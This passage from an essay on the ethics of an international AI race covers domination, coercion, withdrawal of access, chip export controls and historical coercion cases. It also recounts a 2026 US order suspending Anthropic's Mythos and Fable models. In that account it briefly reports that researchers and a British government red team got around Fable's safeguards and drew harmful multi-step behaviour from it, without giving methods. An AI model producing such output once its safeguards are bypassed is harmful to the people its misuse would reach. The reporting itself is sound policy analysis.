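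Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would work for long. As chips and methods improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, so there will be fewer targets. If companies also learned to block cyberattacks and covert sabotage, governments could attack only with missiles, and one that struck the wrong building could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but they add that either might take the risk if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. As the ten-year example shows, a country that expects to lose most of what it has may prefer a terrible war now to surrendering safely later.

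How much losing matters is usually assumed in models of the race, not derived from them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) represent the winner's advantage as a number from 0 to 1, which depends on how hostile the winner is, how far the benefits spread and how quickly winning brings military power. If a safe win is worth 1 and the winner's advantage is 0.7, a loser that avoids catastrophe gets about 0.3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game in which a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Because they doubt that the winner could dominate anyone, they cut its payoff to 3, but they leave the rival's at 0. They caution against putting much weight on the exact figures, but the loser's payoff should presumably be above 0 if the winner cannot dominate, and they say that losing would then be much less horrifying.

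### Gunboats and the bomb

Britain used a technical lead to coerce China in the First Opium War. In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, mostly from British merchants, and Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade. Maddison estimates that China's economy was about six times as large as Britain's in 1820, but Britain had steamships, which could tow its warships up rivers against the wind and current. In July 1842 British forces took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, cutting the main route for sending grain to Beijing. A month later China signed the Treaty of Nanking, which gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars.

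Commodore Matthew Perry got what he wanted from Japan without a war. He sailed into Edo Bay in July 1853 with four American warships, two of them steamers, and delivered a letter asking Japan to open its ports. He said he would return for the answer with more ships. Japan's rulers knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War, their coastal guns were much weaker than his, and Edo, now Tokyo, got much of its food by sea. In March 1854 they agreed to open two ports to American ships. Later treaties opened more ports to trade, limited the tariffs Japan could charge and exempted foreigners from its courts.

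Japan probably grew richer as a result, but Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated in 2005 that the gains from trade were at most 8 or 9 percent of its income. Like B in Case 4, Japan could grow richer and still have a serious complaint, because the Japanese, unlike a better baker's customers, were not free to shop elsewhere.

The United States had a far more frightening lead between August 1945 and August 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, but it gained surprisingly little from that lead. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The Americans sent bombers to Britain as a warning and supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have deterred him from worse, but that is hard to prove either way. It didn't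 make him leave eastern Europe or abandon his own bomb project.

The bargaining model explains much of the difference. China and Japan could not hit back at London or Washington, and a few steamships could blockade them or shell their coasts with few losses. The Soviet army could inflict heavy losses on the United States even in a war the Americans won. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in July 1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 an American military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack might kill 2.7 million people without forcing the Soviet Union to surrender or seriously slowing its army's advance into western Europe.

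The Americans also asked more of Stalin than they had of Japan. Japan could open two ports and still resist the next demand, at least in principle. If Stalin had given up his atomic project, he would have had much less protection against later American demands. He also had to hold out for only four years before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the Soviets the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and their first bomb largely copied it. In 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

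Restraint probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. Some Americans called for a preventive war while the atomic monopoly lasted, and Truman refused. Britain nearly held back in April 1840, when a House of Commons motion criticising the government's conduct towards China failed by only nine votes. If the motion had passed, China might have escaped harm that year, but it would have been just as vulnerable. This raises the question of whether unused power harms the people it could be used against.

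China and the United States are both closer to the Soviet Union's position in 1948 than to Japan's in 1853, because each could do the other terrible damage even if it fell behind in AI. A country with no nuclear weapons and no dependable ally could find itself closer to Japan's. Japan responded to Perry by importing foreign technology as fast as it could. In 1876 Japan sent warships to Korea, which had never entered the race, and forced it to sign a treaty much like those Japan had been made to accept.

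## Is it a harm to be at the winner's mercy if the power is never used?

In Case 5, the leader could take whatever it liked from B but leaves B's income of 125 alone. European lawyers argued for centuries about the closely related question of whether a country may attack a neighbour that has done nothing except grow strong.

### A neighbour's growing power

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave the classic answer in the chapter *Defense of Person and Property* of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). He wrote that only an injury, or the need to prevent one, can justify a war. He rejected some writers' claim that a state could justly attack a neighbour whose "increasing greatness" alarmed it, though he accepted that such an attack might be expedient. He thought that nobody can ever be completely secure, and that people should guard against uncertain dangers with precautions rather than violence.

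In a later chapter, *On the Unjust Causes of War*, Grotius added that before attacking, a state must have good reason to fear its neighbour's intentions as well as its power. The translation in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war* requires "a moral Certainty" about both. If a neighbour builds a fortress on its own land, the worried state has no right to attack, because it can build a fortress too. This is a good answer for fortresses, but it is less comforting to a country that cannot build its own advanced AI.

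The Swiss lawyer Emer de Vattel largely agreed with Grotius in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He thought that a country that grows powerful through good government wrongs nobody, and that power threatens others only when its holder has the will to use it. But he was quicker than Grotius to infer that will from a country's past behaviour. If a rising power had already shown itself greedy or unjust, its neighbours could demand guarantees and, if it refused them, go to war. He compared the neighbours to a traveller in a forest who sees a stranger aim a musket at him and need not wait for the stranger to fire.

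Vattel also thought the right to act grows with both the probability of an attack and the size of the loss. Multiplying the two would give a 2 percent chance of losing 100 the same weight as a 40 percent chance of losing 5, although Vattel wanted countries to be more patient when the possible loss was small. Even if the rising power behaved well, its neighbours could form alliances and offer each other better terms of trade than they offered it.

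Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), sets a stricter test. It requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparations that make this intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. Boasts do not count, and neither does an ordinary arms race unless it breaks an agreed limit. His main example is the June 1967 war. Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and massed its army in the Sinai, and President Nasser had announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first, but he thinks Israel was right to strike because it would otherwise have been open to attack at any time. This vulnerability mattered a great deal to him, but largely because Egypt had created it on purpose.

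By these standards, a country does not injure anyone by building the best AI, even if its president boasts about it. B could not justly attack a leading country that became overwhelmingly strong as a by-product of commercial research. It also could not justly go to war over the missing 20 in Case 1, because Grotius denied that anyone may use force to make others fulfill duties of charity.

However, a grievance can be real without justifying a war. You may not shoot a neighbour for breaking a promise, but you can complain. Vattel convincingly argues that a country can gain power without wronging anyone, but this leaves open whether it may keep that power unchecked. If a new neighbour finds that her front-door key also opens yours, she has done nothing wrong, but you can reasonably ask her to let you change the lock.

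### The kindly master

Republican philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) think you have a reason to object to your neighbour having the key even if they never come in. They start from the example of Roman slavery. A slave with a kind master might do as he pleased and never be beaten, but he was still a slave because he needed his master's permission for everything he did.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that such a slave has latitude but not liberty. Like Suttle, he understands domination as being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it or credibly threatening to do any of these. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time. The worker can speak freely only because her employer is willing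 to let her.

Pettit is concerned only with power of this kind over the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as whom to associate with and where to live. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This protection doesn't always require a law, since the prospect of public disgrace may be enough to restrain the powerful.

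Pettit extended the argument to countries in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). He wanted every people with a representative government to be free of domination by other states, because a people's control over its government is worth much less if a foreign power can tell that government what to do. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), he includes international agencies and multinational companies among the possible dominators. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation has given all these bodies new opportunities to dominate states. An example would be a country whose banks and hospitals all run on one foreign company's AI.

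On this view, the leader in Case 5 dominates B's people, who keep their schools and pensions only because the leader lets them. This is true even though B has 125 instead of 100, just as a slave in a rich household is still a slave. Pettit assumes that the domination of a group matters because of what it means for the individuals in it. So a dictatorship may have a much weaker complaint than a democracy, since its people already had little control over their government.

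### Harm, or a wrong without harm?

Being in somebody's power is often expensive, even if they never use it. Suppose B spends 6 of its 125 on defences against the leader and 3 on a second supplier of AI, in case the leader cuts it off as Washington briefly did to foreign users in June 2026. It also turns down a deal with the leader's rival that would have brought in 4. B's people are 13 worse off than if they had the same technology and no reason to be afraid. On the counterfactual account, the leader's power has harmed them by 13, though they still live better than they did on 100.

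Fear can also cause losses that aren't financial. The Soviet Union never invaded Finland after 1944, and Finland remained a democracy and grew rich. But Finns were careful about what they said in public about their neighbour. In 1974 a Finnish publisher turned down Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, and the Finnish translation came out in Sweden instead. However, the Finns had fought the Soviet Union twice within living memory, so the power they feared had already been used against them.

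Many people call domination a harm because of these burdens, but the burdens arise only if the weaker side knows about the power and reacts to it. Pettit thinks that people can suffer domination without knowing it. If the leader's AI found a way to shut down B's power grid, and the leader kept this secret and never used it, nobody in B would spend anything on protection or watch what they say. If something is still wrong in that case, it is probably better to call it a wrong without harm, like a stranger reading your letters and never using what he learned.

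But wronging people means treating them in some way, and it isn't obvious that a leader treats B in any way by being strong. Whether it does seems to depend on how the leader got its power and whether it could give that power up. A leader that went looking for weaknesses in B's grid and keeps a record of them has done something B can object to. One that is just too large to resist has done much less, though B might still object if the leader rejected an easy and effective check on its power.

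Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that philosophers who worry about domination should worry about inferiority instead. For him, the main problem is that one person ranks below another, and a difference in power has this effect only if the people involved are aware of it. He thinks it makes little sense to rank a person below a state, so on his view the leader's power over B's people cannot make them its inferiors. He accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, but thinks inferiority is more clearly objectionable.

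Kolodny also says that inequalities of power are less objectionable when they are brief, limited to a few areas of life or easy to escape. Even someone who rejects the rest of his view can use these conditions to judge technology races. A six-month lead in one kind of software should worry B much less than a permanent lead in everything, especially if B can buy the software from someone else.

### Could everyone dominate everyone?

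Thomas Simpson objected in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can escape domination as republicans define it. However good the laws are, enough people in your town could join forces to overpower you. Kolodny has developed the same objection. It seems to apply to countries too, since B's neighbours could probably have joined forces to conquer B long before the race began. If that was already domination, the leader's win has not put B in a new kind of position.

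Pettit replies that critics have failed to distinguish the possibility that an existing agent will interfere with you from the possibility that such an agent will come into being. Neighbours who have never made a plan together are not an agent, so they do not dominate anyone yet. In Pettit's example, someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to get out. Similarly, an alliance with a joint command and agreed war plans could dominate B, but eight countries that happen to be near it could not.

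This reply depends on what people know. Suppose all of B's neighbours want to divide up its land, but each wrongly believes the others would object. Pettit's account implies they don't yet dominate B but would if they learned the truth at a summit. He accepts this and says domination is merely likely in the meantime. But B has nearly as much reason to arm itself the day before the summit as the day after. The reply shows that people can escape domination, but suggests that domination isn't the only thing a weak country should worry about.

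### Ability or probability?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argued in 2008 that someone else's power reduces your freedom only to the extent that they are likely to use it. Kramer imagined a giant strong and clever enough to rule his community easily, but who hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thought the community lost no significant freedom. If the leader in Case 5 is as harmless as the giant, B has nothing to complain about.

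Carter pointed out that most people who live under a master do lose some freedom of action. A slave may be able to insult his master or avoid a beating, but probably not both. Likewise, B can criticise the leader or keep its 125, but perhaps not both. So we may not need a special idea of domination to explain what B has lost.

Pettit has argued in earlier work that if freedom depended only on the probability of interference, people could free themselves by flattery. Suppose the leader has a 20 percent chance of interfering with B, and B reduces it to 1 percent by praising the leader at every summit. It would be odd to say that B has made itself freer by grovelling. Carter can answer that B still lacks the freedom to keep its income without grovelling. This answer seems right, and it means that the two sides agree about most cases in which people actually fear the powerful. They disagree mainly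 about the giant, whom nobody needs to flatter.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that a dominated person has reason to be concerned about both the chance of interference and the power itself, however unlikely its use. He doesn't say how much weight the power should have on its own. If B could abolish the leader's power for 5 a year, and everybody knew that the leader would never use it, few of B's voters would want to pay.

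In practice, nobody can know that a country will never use its power, because governments change. Even if the present government is kind, there might be a 2 percent chance each year that a hostile one takes over and uses that power against B. Over thirty years, the chance would be about 45 percent (1 − 0.98³⁰). A government that expects its country to last for centuries should therefore care a great deal about what the leading country could do, even if it agrees with Carter and Kramer.

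### A leader that protects the weak

Some countries are safer because another country is overwhelmingly strong. Suppose that each year a neighbour has a 25 percent chance of taking 20 from B, unless the leader protects it. Without protection, B's expected loss is 5 a year. If the leader protects B but has a 2 percent chance each year of turning on it and taking 50, B's expected loss is only 1 a year. Iceland, which has no army, has relied on a defence agreement with the United States since 1951 for roughly this reason.

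Grotius replied to a grander version of this argument. Some lawyers believed that the Holy Roman Emperor was entitled to rule the whole world, and said that mankind would benefit if he did. Grotius thought that such an empire would be like a ship too big to steer. But even if it did benefit people, he wrote, this would not give anyone a right to rule them. He also rejected the claim that some peoples were fit only for servitude. He argued that reasonable creatures should be free to decide what is good for them.

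So a leader that offers protection has a good defence if B asked for it and can end the arrangement, but a poor one if the leader appointed itself. Iceland's arrangement does well on this test. Iceland depended on its NATO allies, but they needed the American base at Keflavik to track Soviet submarines. Iceland threatened to close the base during its fishing disputes with Britain in the 1970s, and in 1976 Britain accepted most of its demands despite having a far stronger navy.

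### Paying the losers

One way to answer the losers' complaints is to give them some of the winnings. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues, is the best-known proposal for this. It suggests that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company gives away none of its yearly profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of those between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything beyond.

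If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion, far more than any has ever earned, would give away $209 billion, or about $26 for each of 8 billion people. That would be modest for Icelanders but useful to the world's poorest people, especially if the money went only to them.

A company could also share things other than money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) distinguishes between sharing profits, access to AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as computing power and data.

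Payments can fully replace lost income. A yearly gift of 20 would bring B up to 120 in Case 1, and a gift of 5 would restore its original 100 in Case 2. In Case 5, a gift of 10 would raise B's income from 125 to 135, but the leader could still take as much of that as it wanted. The gift might even increase the leader's power, because if B used the money to run hospitals, the leader could threaten to stop paying. In the table, the remedies that raise B's income most are not always the ones that protect B.

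| Remedy | B's income in Cases 1 and 2 | The leader's power in Case 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | Can make up the difference | Unchanged, or greater if B relies on them |
| Access to models on the leader's computers | May raise it | Unchanged, or greater because the leader can end it |
| Copies of the models and chips to run them | May raise it | Smaller if they help B to defend itself |
| A treaty with outside inspectors | Little direct effect | Smaller if somebody can punish a breach |
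| Half the votes and profits in a joint laboratory | Raises it if the laboratory does well | Smaller while the laboratory stays ahead |

B could also spend its payments on defence, but 10 a year will not buy much protection from a country that can outspend it many times over.

### Limiting the leader's power

Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that individuals might be free of domination only if all countries are equally powerful or a global sovereign protects the weak ones. Neither condition seems likely, and it isn't obvious that either would be enough. If ten countries were equally strong, any two of them could ally and threaten a third. A global sovereign would protect B from the leader, but someone would then have to protect B from the sovereign. Pettit prefers to keep separate states and restrain them through international institutions and alliances of weaker states,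 which is close to what Vattel recommended.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China set up a joint AI laboratory, with one chief executive from each country and an equal split of profits and votes. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so China would not have to rely on American kindness while it caught up.

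Each country would still worry that the other was building something better in secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want mutual inspections like those under the New START treaty, which let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces. They argue that the best AI systems will probably need large industrial sites, which are hard to hide. This is plausible for now, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can work out what a computer is doing. New START also stopped working properly when relations broke down over Ukraine, a serious weakness in an arrangement meant to protect rivals from each other.

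A joint laboratory would also do little for bystander countries. It could even make them more vulnerable, because two governments running it together can act as one much more easily than two rivals can. While Washington and Beijing compete, Kazakhstan can at least try to play them off against each other. Other countries would be better protected with votes of their own or copies of the models on their own computers.

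### Why a leader's promises are hard to believe

A leader could promise not to abuse its power, but B would have to consider whether the leader would have reason to keep that promise. Suppose the leader has promised B 10 a year. If breaking the promise would cost the leader 15 a year in lost trade with countries that no longer trusted it, the leader would do better to pay. But once the leader is so far ahead that other countries have no good alternative to trading with it, breaking the promise might cost it only 4 a year. It would then do better not to pay, even though B would need the promise most at that point.

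A stronger state's promise to leave a weaker one alone may not protect it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Keeping the weapons might not have protected Ukraine either, because Moscow had always controlled the launch codes.

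The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a company can benefit when others can sue it, because they are then willing to rely on its promises. A company that signed the Windfall Clause would have this advantage, as long as its government enforced the contract and did not take the money itself. A leading country lacks this advantage because no court can force it to pay.

It should be easier to agree on limits before anybody knows who will win. Goldstein and Salib compare the race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. Two runners at the starting line would be wise to call it off, but one who is half a mile from the finish might prefer to keep running. To put their point in numbers, suppose that winning is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth 0 and sharing control is worth 60. A country with an even chance of winning can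 expect 50 from racing, so it should share control. It should race if it thinks its chance is above 60 percent, and a country that believes it is six months ahead may well think so.

A leader may accept limits even after winning if it needs other countries to trust it. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this happened in England after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had often failed to repay their loans, and nobody could make them. Once Parliament could hold the government to its promises, lenders trusted it much more, and the interest it paid fell from about 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s. Other historians think peace and better banks explain much of the fall. But a leader that wants foreign countries to run their hospitals and power stations on its AI has a similar problem to the English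 kings, because those countries will pay more for a service that the leader can't switch off at will.

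## Is cutting off access a harm or a benefit withheld?

A country that leads in a technology can keep it from another country by never offering it, withdrawing it after people there have come to rely on it, or stopping anyone else from supplying it. It can also threaten one of these unless the other country gives it something. People call all four "cutting off access", but the four leave the other country in very different positions.

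Suppose B's hospitals save 6 a year by using an AI system bought from a third country. The leader has a better system that would save them 10 a year. If the hospitals switch to it, switching back will take two years, during which they will save nothing.

| What the leader does | Yearly savings before | Yearly savings afterwards | Savings if the leader had stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never offers its system | 6 | 6 | 6 |
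| Offers it, then withdraws it | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Stops the third country from supplying B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Extracts 7 by threatening to withdraw it | 10 | 3 | 6 |

If the leader never offers its system, the hospitals miss a gain of 4 but keep everything they had. Each of the other acts leaves them worse off than they were before, and worse off than if the leader had never offered its system. The table also shows why a supplier might want its customers to rely on it. The hospitals would have paid at most 4 a year for the leader's system while they still had the third country's, but they might pay almost 10 once they have given up the third country's system.

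### Taking back help

In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993), the philosopher Jeff McMahan asked when withdrawing help does harm and when it is merely ceasing to help. In one of his cases, a boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger but goes home after hours of waiting, and the flood kills people. In another, a worker seals a cracked pipe that was leaking poison into the water supply, then removes the seal a year later. McMahan thinks the boy lets people die but the worker kills them. The boy had to keep helping to hold back the water, whereas the worker's seal would have kept everyone safe without anything more from him.

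It also matters who takes the help away. If a firefighter moves his net away from one person to catch two others, he lets the first person fall, but if that person's enemy snatches the net, the enemy kills him.

Most frontier models run on their maker's computers, so the maker has to keep supplying them, just as the boy has to keep his finger in the dike. A model that B has downloaded is more like the sealed pipe, which stays sealed without further help. If the leader found a way to disable copies on B's own computers, it would be harming B, even if it had originally given the copies away.

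However, the boy did not weaken the dike. Suppose the villagers had been about to repair it but went home when they saw him. If he then leaves without telling them, they are worse off than if he had never come. B's hospitals are in this position. A sudden withdrawal leaves them worse off by 6 a year for two years, or 12 in total, than if they had never had the leader's system. If the leader gives two years' notice, they can switch back in time and avoid this loss.

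An earlier gain doesn't cancel a later harm, as with the extortion in Case 4. So cutting off the hospitals still harmed them even if, as the leader might reply, they had gained 4 a year from its system and so had no net loss after three years. The reply is stronger if the leader had warned them not to rely on the system, and weaker if it had urged them to switch to it.

### Threat or offer?

Whether a proposal is a threat depends on what we compare the result of refusing it with. In *Coercion* (1969), Nozick suggested the normal or expected course of events, which could mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. He imagined a dealer who usually sells an addict drugs for money, but one day says he will supply them only if the addict beats someone up. This is a threat compared with what usually happens, but it may be an offer compared with what morality requires, because nobody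 has a duty to supply an addict. When the two comparisons disagree, Nozick thought we should use the course of events the recipient prefers. The addict would rather keep buying drugs for money, so Nozick called the proposal a threat.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer distinguished threats from offers by what the recipient is entitled to. A private doctor who will treat a patient only for $100 makes an offer, but a public doctor who is supposed to treat people for free makes a threat if he demands the same $100. Even if the patient has no real choice in either case, only the public doctor threatens to withhold something he owes.

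Suppose the leader tells B that its hospitals will lose their AI system unless B supports the leader at the United Nations. Nozick would call this a threat because the hospitals normally have the system. Wertheimer would call it a threat only if B has a claim to keep the system, perhaps because the leader signed a contract or persuaded B to give up its alternative. If the leader sets the same condition for giving the system to a country that never had it and has no claim to it, both philosophers would call the proposal an offer. Wertheimer's test seems better for deciding whether B has a complaint, though Nozick's better describes how the proposal will feel to people in B.

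### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. In April 2026 the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so they could repair their own code. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join them. The countries included France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the European Union's cybersecurity agency was also about to get access.

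On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed an export control, meaning a ban or licence requirement on supplying a technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

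Commerce did not publish its letter at the time, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that almost everything known about it was second-hand. The immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this with it.

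Anthropic objected that the researchers had found only a narrow way around the safeguards, which exposed minor, known flaws. It argued that recalling a widely used model over this would set a standard that stopped nearly all new releases by every leading company. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from hostile foreigners.

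Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down, though other researchers can repeat its tests on the public models. A British government team that attacks models to test them also found more worrying evidence than Amazon did. Its leader, Xander Davies, said the team had got malicious answers from Fable within hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

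British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that such models raised security concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies like Mistral, a French AI developer.

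On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. About 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its partners abroad.

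Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In his letter, he also reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

### What kind of act was it?

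The order took away access that foreign users already had, and it did so without notice. But Fable had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone can have given up another system for it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Tugendhat's hospitals probably lost time and some unfinished work, a real harm but a small one compared with the reaction in Europe. The harm would have been much greater if the order had come after three years.

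However, the supplier was Anthropic, which wanted to keep serving its foreign customers, and the government stopped it. If we treat the government and the company as separate agents, the government is more like someone pulling away the firefighter's net than like the firefighter moving it himself. If we treat the United States as a single agent, it only stopped supplying its own technology. The first description seems fairer, since a private company had built the model and foreigners were paying that company for it. But every government claims the right to restrict dangerous exports, so this doesn't show that the order was wrong.

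*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Most foreigners had never used GPT-5.6, so the limit delayed a benefit for them.

No public evidence shows that Washington demanded anything from foreign governments for restoring access. Lutnick's warning that the controls could return was addressed to Anthropic. But foreign governments now know that one letter can switch off a model within hours, and they may consider this the next time Washington asks them for something.

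### Tools for defence

Withholding most technologies leaves others no worse off than before, as when the medical researcher in Nozick's example keeps his drug to himself. But people denied tools for repairing software can end up worse off than before, because similar tools help attackers.

Suppose attackers can find 5 serious flaws in the software that runs B's power grid, and a powerful AI model would let them find 40. If B gets an equally good model first and repairs four-fifths of those flaws, 8 remain for attackers to find. Without the model, B is exposed to all 40, which is 32 more than if it had the model and 35 more than before anyone had built one. So a country without the model may end up less safe than it was before, even if nobody takes anything from it.

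The leader's responsibility depends partly on where the attackers got their model. If a rival company developed it independently, the leader has only failed to protect B. If the attackers stole or copied the leader's own model, the leader's work helped create the danger, so the leader has a much stronger duty to help with repairs, like a factory that has leaked waste into a river and owns the only filters.

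The government has a good reply as long as no attacker has such a model. B then has only 5 open flaws that anyone can find, so B may be safer if the leader keeps the model private than if everyone gets it. Release looks even worse if B is slow to make repairs, because repairing only half of the 40 flaws leaves 20 open instead of 8. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

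But this reply works only for short delays. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A two-week delay before then may do little damage, but a year's delay could leave B defenceless when those models arrive. The reply also does not justify giving the model back to a hundred American organisations before a hospital in an allied country. A government may reasonably protect its own hospitals first, as it might vaccinate its own citizens first, but this is favouritism in an emergency, and it becomes harder to defend the longer foreigners have to wait.

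Foreigners also benefit from repairs that others make. If an American company fixes a flaw in software that B's power grid uses, B can install the update without access to the model. But attackers can study the update to work out which flaw it fixed, so B has to install it quickly. B gets no such help with software it wrote itself.

### Holding a rival back with chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they stop companies in other countries from supplying them to China. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead.

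A country can widen its lead by improving or by holding its rival back. Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing power and China would have 60 under free trade. If export controls reduce China's total to 30, the American lead grows from 40 to 70, even though the United States has gained no computing power. Similarly, a baker who gets ahead by persuading every miller not to sell flour to her rival can't justify doing so by pointing to the quality of her own bread.

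Supporters of the controls answer that China is a military rival as well as a commercial one. Armies can use AI to plan operations, design weapons and break into computers, and nobody has to sell weapons to someone who may use them against him. A ban on sales to the Chinese military alone would be easy to evade, because a civilian company could buy the chips and pass them on. On this view, the controls are a mild form of self-defence, since the United States is only refusing to trade. Grotius and Vattel thought a neighbour's growing power did not justify war, but both allowed precautions against it.

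Self-defence is a strong argument for a country's refusal to sell its own chips. It is a weaker reason to stop others from selling theirs, though some of them share the worry about military use. Self-defence also has to be proportionate. If the Chinese military would use 5 of every 100 chips, a complete ban keeps the other 95 from hospitals, universities and ordinary companies. Whether the ban is proportionate depends on what the military could do with its 5, which outsiders can only guess.

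American policy has not always treated the chips as weapons. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip for a 25 percent share. Giving the government a share of the revenue does not obviously make a chip less dangerous. A better defence of these sales is that slightly older chips keep Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers, but that is an argument about market share and leverage.

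Critics also say that controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which could make it less dependent in the long run. That may be true, but the controls have had some effect in the meantime. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued a rule restricting this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), data centres anywhere will need a licence for covered chips if they give companies from China, Russia and some other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that Commerce said it wanted to close a loophole in its existing restrictions.

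The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements. An American company may therefore be able to build a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The exemption makes sense as a security measure, because Commerce can probably supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives those companies an advantage over local firms that have done nothing wrong.

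### Weaponised interdependence

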